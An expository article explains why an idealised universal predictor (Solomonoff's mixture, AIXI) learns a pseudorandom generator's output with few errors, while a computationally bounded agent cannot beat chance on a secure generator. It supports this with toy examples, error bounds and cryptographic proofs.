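# Predicting a pseudorandom generator: AIXI compared with agents of limited computing power

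## Pseudorandom generators and what it means to predict one

A pseudorandom generator is a short deterministic program that stretches a small random input, the seed, into a much longer sequence of bits that looks random. Computers use these generators when they need many random-looking numbers and true randomness is scarce, as in simulations and cryptography. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jax, a software library for numerical computing, which makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. Only the seed is chosen at random, and the same seed always gives the same bits.

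A few lines of code and a seed therefore determine the whole sequence, but how well a predictor does on it can depend on its computing power. An idealised predictor with unlimited computation makes a modest number of mistakes and then predicts practically every later bit correctly. One with realistic computing power may find no pattern and do no better than chance.

Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, illustrates the puzzle with a 1,000-bit seed and a 10-billion-bit output. The seed and the program together describe the output completely, and very few strings of that length have such a short description. In principle, then, the output is clearly non-random. But if the generator is good, its outputs pass any fast test about as often as truly random strings do. The compression program gzip, for instance, would rarely shorten one. Shen explains that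 the difference is obvious only to someone who has the seed, and that there is no practical way to recover the seed from the output.

### A toy generator

A generator small enough to work by hand has a whole number from 0 to 15 as its state, and its first state is the seed. To get the next state, it multiplies the current one by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16 (x → 5x + 3 mod 16). For each state, including the seed, it outputs the top bit, which is the first digit of the state in four-digit binary. This bit is 1 if the state is 8 or more and 0 otherwise.

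From seed 7, the first states are 7, 6, 1, 8, 11 and the first bits are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The states run through all sixteen numbers before returning to 7, so the output repeats the sequence 0001110111100010. Any other seed gives the same loop from a different starting point. This toy is a linear congruential generator, an old and still common type. With only sixteen seeds it offers no security, but it is useful here because readers can check every claim about it by hand.

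### The prediction game

A predictor reads the bits so far, gives a probability for the next one, then sees that bit and repeats the process. Schubert (1977), in *Predictability and Randomness*, compares such a prediction to a weather forecast that gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow. Formally, the predictor assigns to every finite string x a probability p(x) that the sequence begins with x. These probabilities must satisfy p(x) = p(x0) + p(x1), where x0 and x1 are x followed by a 0 and a 1. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is then p(x1)/p(x).

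One way to score a predictor is to count its errors. It guesses the bit to which it gives the higher probability, tossing a coin if the two are equal, and its score is the number of wrong guesses. Log loss is a finer score because it takes the probabilities themselves into account. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred, summed over the sequence. A forecast of one half gives a loss of exactly 1 bit whichever bit occurs. A forecast of 90% gives a loss of 0.15 bits if the favoured bit occurs and 3.3 if the other one does. Since the successive forecasts multiply to give p of the whole string, the total log loss on a string x is −log₂ p(x).

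Suppose a predictor knows the toy generator's rule but not the seed, and treats all sixteen seeds as equally likely. The true seed is 7.

- Eight of the sixteen seeds begin with a 0, so the first bit gets probability 1/2.
- Five of those eight go on with another 0, which gives the second bit 5/8.
- Three of the five, namely seeds 0, 4 and 7, have a third 0, which gives 3/5.
- Seeds 0 and 7 continue with a 1 and seed 4 does not, so the fourth bit gets 2/3.
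- Seeds 0 and 7 disagree about the fifth bit, which gets 1/2.

That fifth bit is a 1, which leaves only seed 7. Every later forecast is certain and correct. The five probabilities multiply to 1/16, so the total log loss is 4 bits, however long the game lasts. A predictor that always answers one half has a log loss of 5 bits by this point and 1,000 bits after a thousand predictions.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that an outcome of probability p has a code of roughly log(1/p) bits, so good forecasts amount to short descriptions. Here the short description is the seed, which is why the loss equals the seed's length of 4 bits. By the same reasoning, with Shen's sizes, a predictor that can weigh all the seeds loses at most 1,000 bits, while one that always answers one half loses 10 billion.

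### Short descriptions and fast programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Ten thousand digits of 010101… have low complexity, because a short program can print "01" five thousand times. Ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. Finzi and colleagues show that, because there are few short programs, the share of strings that can be shortened by c bits or more is below 2^−c. For ten bits, that is fewer than one string in a thousand. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. No algorithm can compute K for every string, and K does not measure how long the shortest program takes to run.

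Running time separates a realistic predictor from an ideal one. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of its input. For a seed of n bits, a method that takes n³ steps needs a billion of them at n = 1,000, which a modern computer can handle easily. Trying every seed takes at least 2^n steps. The toy generator requires only sixteen trials, but for a 1,000-bit seed the number of trials has 302 digits, and each additional bit doubles that number.

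Whether a generator's output counts as random depends on the definition of randomness. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) distinguishes three theories. Claude Shannon's information theory treats randomness as missing information, which a generator cannot add to, so the output from a k-bit seed has at most k bits of it. Kolmogorov's theory treats randomness as missing structure, and the output is not random because a short program can produce it. The theory behind modern cryptography defines randomness relative to an observer's computing power. It is the only one of the three under which a deterministic program can turn a short seed into a long sequence that counts as random. Finzi and colleagues prove that when a secure generator stretches k bits into n, the output has nearly n bits of unpredictability for an observer limited to polynomial time, but at most k bits by Shannon's measure.

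### What a predictor knows and what it can compute

Someone may fail to predict a sequence because they lack information or because they lack computing power. Goldreich illustrates the difference with a game in which Alice flips a coin and Bob has to call it before it lands. If Bob calls before the flip, he wins half the time. If he calls while the coin is in the air, its motion already determines the result in principle, but he has no accurate measurements of that motion, so he still wins half the time. Instruments that record everything relevant don't improve his odds if he can't process the data before the coin lands. He can hope to do substantially better only if the instruments feed a computer fast enough to solve the equations of motion in time.

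The relevant information about a generator is its code and its seed. A generator is secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from random bits. For a secure generator, the results for each combination are as follows.

| What the predictor knows at the start | No limit on computation | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Code and seed | No errors: it runs the generator | No errors: it runs the generator |
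| Code, but not the seed | Log loss of at most the seed's length | Hardly better than one half per bit |
| Neither | Finitely many errors, for an ideal predictor that no computer can run | Hardly better than one half per bit |

The important case is the one where the predictor knows the generator's code but not its seed. Unpredictability doesn't depend on keeping the code secret, since the designer fixes the generator first and an opponent may then build a predictor around it, even one that uses far more time than the generator does. The first stretch of output also contains enough information to identify the seed. In the toy example, five bits are always enough, and with a 1,000-bit seed, somewhat more than 1,000 bits typically are. From then on, the data and the code together determine every later bit. The bounded predictor is then like Bob with his instruments and no computer, because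 it has the information it needs but not the computing power to use it.

### AIXI and the bounded agent

The ideal predictor goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of the 1960s. It is a Bayesian mixture, written M, over all computable hypotheses about where the sequence comes from. Each hypothesis is a program, and each extra bit of length halves its starting weight, so a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth as much. AIXI, an idealised agent due to Marcus Hutter, extends this predictor to choosing actions. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes a cycle in which the agent takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. It chooses actions to maximise its expected reward, averaged over all the programs that might be running its environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that other agents can beat AIXI in particular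 environments, but none has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the weights that AIXI uses. In the prediction game, guesses don't change the sequence, so the comparison depends almost entirely on how the agent predicts rather than how it plans.

A bounded agent works under a limit on its computation, usually time polynomial in the length of the seed. Within that limit it can use any method. It may know the generator's code, learn from the bits it sees and change its approach as it goes. Efficient machine-learning models are agents of this kind, and *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) reports that any such model which matches a cryptographic generator's output at least as well as the uniform distribution does must itself be essentially uniform. The model has to treat the output as random, much as people treat a coin toss as random because the physics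 is too complicated to work out. This assumes that secure generators exist, which most researchers in the field believe but nobody has proved. Goldberg and colleagues still list the existence of secure cryptography among the open questions of computational complexity.

### Three senses of "easy to predict"

Whether the universal predictor or the bounded agent finds a generator easier to predict depends on what "easy" means.

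Predicting a pseudorandom generator usually means forecasting most of its bits correctly. By that standard, the task is easy for the universal predictor. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the number of errors it makes on a computable sequence is at most about 1.4 times the length of a program that generates the sequence. A bounded agent facing a secure generator gets about half the bits wrong for as long as it can keep predicting.

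"Easy" can also mean requiring little computation, and then the order reverses. The bounded agent can answer one half every time without calculating anything or looking at the earlier bits, whereas no algorithm can compute the forecasts of M exactly. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that nobody can actually use the method for inference or decisions. Low computation alone does not make a forecast good, since answering "certainly 1" every time requires just as little and would predict very badly. Answering one half is different because, against a secure generator, the agent cannot noticeably improve on it with any amount of further computation within its limits.

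The remaining sense is calibration. A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies of the events. Schubert's example is a predictor that gives a 1 a probability of 70% on many occasions and sees a 1 on about 70% of them. By this measure, the universal predictor and the bounded agent do equally well in the long run. The universal predictor's forecasts approach certainty and come true. The bounded agent's constant forecast of one half matches the frequency of ones, which must be close to a half in nearly every output of a secure generator, because otherwise counting the ones would distinguish the output from random bits. In the toy generator's loop, exactly eight of the sixteen bits are ones, so a constant forecast of one half is perfectly calibrated there too, even though anyone who has seen the loop once can predict every bit that follows.

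## How a universal Bayesian predictor learns a generator

The previous section's predictor, which was given the toy generator's rule but not its seed, is a Bayesian predictor that finds the seed by elimination. When the true seed is 7, it narrows down its sixteen candidates as follows.

| Output so far | Remaining seeds | Number | Total log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 15 | 16 | 0 |
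| 0 | 0 to 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | 1.68 |
| 000 | 0, 4, 7 | 3 | 2.42 |
| 0001 | 0, 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 00011 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

The loss always equals 4 minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of remaining seeds, so it cannot exceed 4 bits. It eventually reaches 4 bits for every seed, but sooner for some seeds than for others. Seed 2 produces 0, 1, 0, and the predictor gives these bits probabilities of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/3. Their product is 1/16, so the loss reaches 4 bits after three bits of output, when only seed 2 remains.

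The predictor guesses whichever bit most of the remaining seeds produce, so a wrong guess removes at least half of them. Four halvings reduce sixteen candidates to one, so the predictor makes at most four wrong guesses, whatever the seed. In the toy, the actual maximum is three, which happens with seed 2 if the opening coin toss gives the wrong bit. The predictor also doesn't need to wait for the output to repeat, which takes sixteen bits.

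### A 128-bit seed

A 128-bit seed has 2^128 possible values. If the outputs from different seeds look unrelated, as they do with a good generator, each new bit rules out about half of the remaining candidates. While many candidates remain, the forecasts stay close to one half and the log loss grows by about one bit per step. After 128 steps, on average about one wrong seed still matches the output. Ten steps later, the chance that any wrong seed still matches is about one in a thousand.

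During this stretch, the predictor's guesses are hardly better than coin tosses, so about 64 of them are wrong. After that it makes no more errors, and its total loss stays at 128 bits.

The worst case is 128 errors, by the same halving argument. Hutter proves in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that, in general, a Bayesian who gives equal weight to N deterministic hypotheses, one of which is true, makes at most log₂ N errors. No smaller limit holds for every set of hypotheses. For example, if the set contains a sequence for each possible run of 128 bits, one of those sequences contradicts every guess the predictor makes in that run.

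Elimination works equally well on secure and insecure generators, because it takes no account of the time needed to check 2^128 seeds.

### Solomonoff's mixture

So far the predictor has had the generator's code. Without it, the predictor needs hypotheses that cover every possible generator, and a starting weight for each hypothesis. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed basing the weights on a universal Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. A sequence gets a high prior probability if short inputs make the machine print it. The paper contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin later supplied the mathematical framework, and Solomonoff published the first error estimate in 1978.

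*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) connects Solomonoff's mixture to two older principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham is associated with preferring the simplest. The mixture keeps every hypothesis that fits the data but gives longer ones less weight.

One way to define the mixture M is to imagine a universal machine that runs a random program. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes feeding the machine fair coin flips as its input. M(x) is then the probability that its output begins with the string x. Any particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so M(x) adds up these probabilities over all the programs that produce x:

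M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), over the programs p whose output begins with x.

To avoid counting a program twice, the sum leaves out any program that merely adds unnecessary bits to the end of another.

The other definition is a weighted average of hypotheses:

M(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(x).

Here ν is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to sequences, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. The sum includes every computable probability distribution. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) note in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

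M's forecasts, M(x0)/M(x) and M(x1)/M(x), sum to slightly less than one because some programs print x and then nothing more. Hutter rescales them to sum to one. This raises the probability of the true bit, so it cannot make the error bounds worse.

Suppose a generator's code takes 1,872 bits and its seed another 128. Each seed then gives a 2,000-bit program with a starting weight of 2^−2,000, and the 2^128 programs together have a weight of 2^−1,872. M therefore includes the predictions of a Bayesian who knows the code and averages over the seeds, but these predictions start with a tiny share of the total weight. As the bits arrive, programs whose output doesn't match them lose all their weight, and the relative weight of the rest grows.

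### The error bound

M's guarantees rest on a property called dominance. For every computable hypothesis μ and every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) · μ(x).

This follows from the definition of M as a weighted average, because the right-hand side is one term in the sum and no other term is negative.

A generator with a fixed seed corresponds to a hypothesis that gives probability 1 to every prefix of the generator's output. The complexity K of that hypothesis is, up to a constant, the length of the shortest program for the sequence, counting the seed as part of the program. Chernov and colleagues derive a bound on prediction from dominance in a few steps.

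1. By dominance, M gives the first n bits of the output a probability of at least 2^−K, however large n is.
2. Taking logarithms, −ln M of those n bits is at most K ln 2.
3. Since the successive forecasts multiply to give M of the whole string, this quantity is the sum of −ln M(next bit) over the n steps, where M(next bit) is the probability that M gave to the bit that occurred.
4. For any probability p, 1 − p is at most −ln p. Therefore

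Σ |1 − M(next bit)| ≤ K ln 2.

For a 2,000-bit program, the sum always stays below about 1,386. An infinite sum can stay finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the probabilities M assigns to the true bits approach 1. The sum is also the average number of errors a predictor would make if it picked its guesses at random using M's probabilities.

Hutter uses a simple counting argument to bound the errors of a predictor that always guesses the likelier bit. When the predictor guesses wrong, it has given the true bit a probability of at most one half, so each error adds at least 1 bit of log loss. The total loss is at most K bits, so the predictor makes at most K errors. On the output of a 2,000-bit program, it makes at most about 2,000 errors in total. A more general theorem, which also covers random sources, gives a looser bound of about 1.39 times K in this case, consistent with the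 figure of 1.4 in the previous section.

The same reasoning limits how often M can assign the true bit a probability of 90% or less. Each such forecast adds at least 0.15 bits to M's total log loss, so M can make at most about 13,000 of them on this sequence.

Knowing the code reduces the maximum loss from 2,000 bits to 128. The difference of 1,872 bits is the length of the code, which M has to learn from the data.

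*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the bound as a comparison between predictors. On every sequence, the log loss of a mixture exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log₂ of that predictor's starting weight. One predictor in M has a very short program and always forecasts one half. M's log loss therefore never exceeds that predictor's by more than a small constant number of bits, even on physical coin tosses. On a generator's output, M's advantage over that predictor grows without limit.

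Sterkenburg also questions whether the preference for short programs explains M's success. The proof needs only dominance, which holds for any mixture that gives every computable hypothesis some weight. With other weights, the number of errors on a generator would still be finite, but the length of the generator's program would no longer be the limit.

### When the errors come

The bound limits the number of errors but not when they occur. For example, a program that prints a trillion zeros and then starts a generator is only slightly longer than the generator's own program, because counting to a trillion takes few instructions. On this program's output, M soon assigns high probability to zeros, and most of its errors come after the trillionth bit. Chernov and colleagues point out that M's universality rules out useful guarantees about its accuracy at any particular step.

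After the predictor has seen a string x, its remaining loss has a proven bound of K(μ|x) + K(ℓ(x)), up to a constant. The first term is the length of the shortest program that computes μ from x, and the second is the complexity of the length of x. One example is a sequence that repeats a single 512-by-512 colour picture. If the picture has no structure, the original bound allows more than six million errors. Once the predictor has seen the picture one time, the new bound allows only a constant number.

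The new bound also helps with generators that have long seeds. If the code takes 1,872 bits and the seed a million, the original bound allows about a million errors. But somewhat more than a million bits of output typically identify the seed, and a short program can recover it by running the generator on every seed until one reproduces that output. Given this output x, the complexity of the sequence is therefore at most about the length of the code, and the length of x adds only about 40 bits. The remaining loss is at most about 1,900 bits plus a constant.

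### Why running time makes no difference

The program that recovers the million-bit seed might need 2^1,000,000 trials, but it still counts as short because K measures only a program's length. Running time does not affect M either. A program whose output begins with x adds its full weight to M, whether it takes a microsecond or longer than the age of the universe to produce x.

The proof of the error bound uses only the fact that a program of a certain length produces the generator's sequence. A generator that needs a century for each bit has the same bound as a fast one with a program of equal length. The generator's security doesn't affect the bound either, since security concerns what a test can achieve in limited time. A later section proves that no computable predictor can have the same guarantee for all computable sequences.

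### Fresh randomness

The guarantee holds only if a single finite program produces the whole sequence. If the source keeps adding bits from a physical process such as electrical noise, there may be no such program.

If a generator takes a fresh 128-bit seed from a physical source after every million outputs, each new seed adds about 128 bits to the predictor's loss and about 64 errors. The errors never stop, but they remain rare. If every bit is instead a fresh toss of a fair coin, any predictor gets half the bits wrong on average.

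When the source is random but follows a computable probability distribution, M can still learn the probabilities. Hutter compares it with an informed predictor, which knows the true distribution from the start. If the informed predictor makes E errors on average, M makes at most about √E more, up to a constant factor that depends on the complexity of the distribution. Their error rates therefore converge, though both may keep making errors forever.

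Hutter illustrates this with a betting game that uses two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with two black and four white. In each round, the dealer chooses a die by a deterministic rule, and the player bets $3 on the colour. A correct guess returns $5. A player who knows the rule bets on the likelier colour, is wrong a third of the time, and earns an average of about 33 cents a round. A player who uses M without knowing the rule should be in profit after about 229 × K rounds, where K is the complexity of the rule and the dice together.

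The dealer's rule could be a secure generator that uses each die about half the time. If K is 2,000 bits, M should be in profit after roughly 460,000 rounds. The colours look like fair coin tosses to a player limited to polynomial time. That player can't guess noticeably more than half of them correctly, and loses about 50 cents a round for as long as the game continues.

### AIXI in the prediction game

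AIXI has a harder problem than M because its actions may affect what happens next. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) therefore generalises Solomonoff's mixture so that each hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. AIXI plans up to some horizon, the last step whose reward it counts.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, in which Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, applies AIXI to the prediction game. At each step, the agent guesses the next bit and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It needs no other observation, because the guess and the reward together reveal the bit. If the agent knew the true probabilities, it would guess the more likely bit at every step, whatever its horizon.

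When the agent has to learn the sequence, Hutter proves that it makes fewer than 2^(K+c) errors, where c is a constant. For a 2,000-bit program, M makes at most about 2,000 errors, while the limit for AIXI is a number with at least 603 digits. No real sequence is that long, so the AIXI bound guarantees nothing in practice. The proof also applies only to a version of AIXI that maximises just its next reward.

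The result for AIXI is weaker because its probabilities of reward for the two guesses need not add up to one. Some of its hypotheses predict a reward for both guesses, and others for neither. M divides its probability between 0 and 1, so a wrong guess always removes at least half of the remaining weight. AIXI might give a guess of 0 a 1% chance of reward and a guess of 1 a 0.9% chance. It would then guess 0, and if this was wrong, it would lose only 1% of the remaining weight.

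Hutter's proof limits the number of errors by showing that each one removes a minimum amount of weight. The true environment is one of the hypotheses, has a weight of at least 2^−(K+c), and always rewards the right guess. For each guess, AIXI adds up the weight of the hypotheses that would reward it, and it picks the guess with the highest total. That total is therefore always at least 2^−(K+c). A wrong guess eliminates all the hypotheses that would have rewarded it. The total weight of all hypotheses starts at 1 and can't fall below zero, so AIXI can make at most 2^(K+c) errors.

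For some other tasks, an exponential number of errors is unavoidable. An agent trying to open a lock with a random 20-bit combination, and learning only whether each attempt worked, may need about a million attempts. In the prediction game, each error reveals the right answer, so there is reason to hope for fewer errors. Hutter had a "strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that a bound proportional to K exists, and could not construct a sequence on which AIXI made more errors than that.

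### The choice of universal machine

Both M and AIXI depend on the universal machine used to measure program length. Suppose one machine requires a 10,000-bit password before it runs ordinary programs. The 2,000-bit generator then needs 12,000 bits, and M may make up to 12,000 errors on it. The number of errors remains finite because changing the machine adds at most a constant to K, but that constant can be large. Sterkenburg notes that for a given sequence, the choice of machine can change the complexity by any amount.

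The choice of machine can harm AIXI much more. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) report that no similar guarantee is known for AIXI, and that unlucky or adversarial choices of machine can make it "misbehave drastically". They call AIXI a relative theory that depends on the machine, although Hutter had presented it as a theory without adjustable parameters.

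*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs several such cases. One uses an indifference prior, under which an agent that cares only about its first m steps regards all ways of acting as equally good. For any given m, some universal machine produces such a prior. In the prediction game, the agent's guesses would then depend only on how it breaks ties.

A dogmatic prior, which gives great weight to environments that punish any departure from a chosen policy, can cause permanent errors. AIXI then follows that policy as long as the policy's expected future reward does not fall too close to zero. The policy could be to guess 0 every time. On a typical generator's output, this guess is right about half the time, so an agent that plans many steps ahead still expects a fair amount of reward. It would guess 0 forever and get about half the bits wrong, even though its mixture would eventually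 predict the result of each guess correctly.

The version that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem. Once its mixture gives a guess of 0 little chance of success, the expected reward for that guess is close to zero, and the agent no longer has to follow the policy. This is consistent with Hutter's finite bound. There is no general guarantee for longer horizons. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this fails for some universal priors.

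The trap exists because AIXI's initial hypotheses include some in which its guesses affect the sequence. If they included only sequences that don't depend on its guesses, its best action at each step would be to guess the bit to which M assigns the higher probability, and it would make at most K errors, as M does.

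## Why a bounded agent cannot predict a secure generator

A bounded agent that knows a generator's code could try to imitate the universal predictor by comparing every seed's output with the bits it has seen. With a long seed, this takes far too much time. That alone doesn't prove that the agent must fail, because there may be a shortcut that avoids the search, as there is for several widely used generators described in a later section. A secure generator has no shortcut, a property that cryptographers define exactly.

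### The definition of security

The definition of a secure generator comes from work by Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao in the early 1980s. A generator G stretches a seed of k bits into n bits, where n is larger than k but at most a fixed power of k. G must run in polynomial time.

A test is an efficient algorithm, possibly one that tosses coins, that reads a string of n bits and accepts or rejects it. Its advantage is the difference between how often it accepts the generator's outputs and how often it accepts truly random strings:

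advantage = |Pr[test accepts G(s)] − Pr[test accepts u]|

Here s is a random seed and u is the result of n fair coin tosses. G is secure if every polynomial-time test has a negligible advantage. "Negligible" means that as k grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², and so on for every fixed power of k.

The toy generator's sixteen seeds produce sixteen different five-bit strings, out of 32 possible ones. A test that accepts only those sixteen strings accepts everything the generator produces, but accepts a random five-bit string only half the time, so it has a large advantage of 1/2.

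Blum and Micali used a condition closer to the prediction game, the next-bit test. A next-bit predictor reads the first i bits of an output and guesses bit i + 1, and its advantage is its success rate minus one half. A generator passes the test if every polynomial-time predictor has a negligible advantage at every position. Yao proved that a generator passes this test if and only if it is secure.

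### What the definition covers

The probabilities are averages over all 2^k seeds, so a secure generator may have a few seeds whose output is easy to predict. For example, the seed 000…0 might produce only zeros, but a random 128-bit seed takes this value with probability less than 10^-38.

The definition also covers every efficient algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of and ones an opponent designs for this particular generator. Meeting it is therefore much harder than passing a list of standard statistical tests, and experiments can refute a generator's security but not establish it.

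Requiring an advantage of exactly zero would rule out every generator, because a test can pick a k-bit seed at random, run the generator on it, and accept if the result matches the string, which gives an advantage of about 2^−k. But allowing any advantage below a fixed threshold such as 1% would be too lenient. By running a test with advantage ε on about 1/ε² strings, an opponent can tell fairly reliably whether they are random or are generator outputs from different seeds. An advantage of 1/k requires about k² strings, which is feasible, while an advantage of 2^−k requires about 4^k.

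The seed length has to grow because trying every seed of a fixed length takes a constant number of steps, and any constant, however large, counts as polynomial time. For a generator with 128-bit seeds, cryptographers instead use concrete limits, for example that no test with fewer than 2^80 steps has an advantage above one in a million.

### Programs with the seed built in

For any particular seed, a short, fast program that contains the seed and runs the generator predicts its output perfectly. This seems to contradict the claim that no efficient agent can predict a secure generator.

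The definition of a secure generator fixes the predictor before the seed is drawn, so the predictor cannot rely on having the right seed built in. For a 128-bit seed, a program with one built-in seed has a 2^−128 chance of containing the right one. With a million built-in seeds, the chance is still only about 3 × 10^−33. To cover 1% of the possible seeds, the program would need to contain more than 10^36 of them, which is more than any computer could store.

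The universal predictor weighs all of these programs at once. A bounded agent could in principle be any one of them, but it cannot efficiently work out which one it should be. Security is therefore a property of a generator with a random seed, not of any single output string.

### Turning a predictor into a test, and a test into a predictor

The simple half of Yao's equivalence turns a next-bit predictor into a test that distinguishes generated strings from random ones. Suppose a predictor guesses bit i + 1 of a generated string correctly with probability 1/2 + δ. The test runs the predictor on the first i bits of a string and accepts if the guess matches the next bit, so it accepts generated strings with probability 1/2 + δ. In a random string, the next bit is independent of the first i bits, so the test accepts with probability exactly 1/2, which gives it an advantage of δ.

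Conversely, any successful test yields a predictor. This direction is more surprising, because a test can use the whole string at once and need not predict anything. It might count the ones, or check whether gzip shortens the string. The proof is known as a hybrid argument.

1. For each i from 0 to n, let Hᵢ be a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are coin tosses. H₀ is completely random and Hₙ is a full output of the generator.
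2. Let pᵢ be the probability that the test accepts Hᵢ. If the test has advantage ε, then pₙ − p₀ = ε. (If it accepts random strings more often than generated ones, swap its answers.)
3. The n differences pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ add up to ε, so their average is ε/n and at least one of them is that large.
4. To predict bit i + 1 from the first i bits, pick a guess b at random, add coin tosses for the rest of the string, and run the test on the result. If the test accepts, answer b. If it rejects, answer the opposite.
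5. This predictor is right with probability 1/2 + (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ).

To check the last step, let a be the chance that the test accepts when b is the true bit, and w the chance that it accepts when b is wrong. When b is true, the string is distributed like Hᵢ₊₁, so a = pᵢ₊₁. When b is random, the string is distributed like Hᵢ, so pᵢ = (a + w)/2. The predictor is right if b is true and the test accepts, or if b is wrong and the test rejects. Its success rate is therefore a/2 + (1 − w)/2. Substituting w = 2pᵢ − a gives 1/2 + pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ.

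The predictor doesn't even need to know which difference is largest. If it picks a position at random, its advantage averages ε/n.

With the toy generator and the test that accepts its sixteen five-bit outputs, the numbers are as follows.

| Bits from the generator | Chance that the test accepts | Advantage in predicting the last of those bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16/32 | – |
| 1 | 16/32 | 0 |
| 2 | 17/32 | 1/32 |
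| 3 | 18/32 | 1/32 |
| 4 | 24/32 | 6/32 |
| 5 | 32/32 | 8/32 |

The predictor gets the fifth bit right 75% of the time. It is always right for the eight seeds that the first four bits identify, and right half the time for the other eight, which form pairs whose outputs differ only in the fifth bit. Its advantages on the five bits average 1/10, which is the test's advantage of 1/2 divided by 5.

Dividing by n can make an advantage very small. A test with a 1% advantage on a million bits guarantees only a predictor with an average advantage of one in a hundred million. This doesn't affect the definition, because n is at most a fixed power of k, so a non-negligible advantage divided by n is still non-negligible.

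The equivalence also shows that reading the output backwards doesn't make it easier to predict. An algorithm that guessed earlier bits from later ones better than chance would give a test that distinguishes the output from random bits, and the hybrid argument would turn that test into a forward predictor.

The result limits how much better than a coin toss a bounded agent can do in the prediction game. If its advantage per guess never exceeds one in a billion, then in a million guesses it gets, on average, at most a thousandth of a guess more right than a coin would. It makes about 500,000 errors, while a Bayesian who knows the generator's code and can weigh all the 128-bit seeds makes about 64.

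### The cost of searching for the seed

A 128-bit seed has 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible values. A machine that tested 10^18 of them every second would take about 10^13 years to try them all, almost 800 times the age of the universe. After a full year, the chance that it had reached the right seed would be about one in ten trillion. A machine a thousand times faster would still take about 11 billion years to try them all.

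Preparing a table of outputs in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the table would have 3.4 × 10^38 entries. A quantum computer could use Grover's search algorithm to reduce the number of steps to roughly the square root, which is 2^64. Doubling the length of the seed would bring the number of steps back up to about 2^128.

All this assumes that the agent knows the generator's code. An agent that had to search through all programs of up to 2,000 bits would face more than 10^602 candidates, some of which run forever without producing anything.

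A recent result concerns how much an algorithm can improve on exhaustive search. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. A seed search can be written as a 3-SAT problem whose variables stand for the bits of the seed and the intermediate values in the generator's computation. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proved this hypothesis false. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows like n log log n/√(log n), slightly more slowly than n.

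The discovery doesn't make seed searches practical, because the running time is still far above polynomial. Fortnow points out that the algorithm brings no improvement for problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A seed search has a similar difficulty, as a generator's computation usually has many more intermediate values than its seed has bits. The improvement also appears only on inputs too large for any computer to store. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

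### One-way functions

No one has proved that secure generators exist. The belief that they do rests on the assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on average. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. Computers can do it almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer quickly recover the primes from their product.

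Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved in a 1999 paper that secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A secure generator that stretches k bits into 2k is itself a one-way function. If an efficient algorithm could often recover a seed from the output, the generator would not be secure. A test could run that algorithm on any string, run the generator on the seed it returned, and accept if the result matched the string. The test would often accept generated strings but almost never random ones, because at most 2^k of the 2^(2k) possible strings are outputs of the generator.

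Building a generator from a one-way function is harder. The simplest case is a one-way function f that rearranges the k-bit strings, so that each string is the output of exactly one input. If x is random, f(x) is also random. To produce an output longer than the seed x, the generator needs one more bit that x determines but nobody can efficiently predict from f(x).

Oded Goldreich and Levin found a way to get such a bit. They take a second random string r and compute the parity of the bits of x in the positions where r has a 1. The parity is 1 if an odd number of those bits are ones. An algorithm that could always predict this parity from f(x) and r could be used to invert f. Its prediction for r = 100…0 would be the first bit of x, its prediction for r = 010…0 would be the second, and k such predictions would give all of x. Goldreich and Levin proved that a predictor only slightly better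 than chance would also be enough, though recovering x then takes more predictions.

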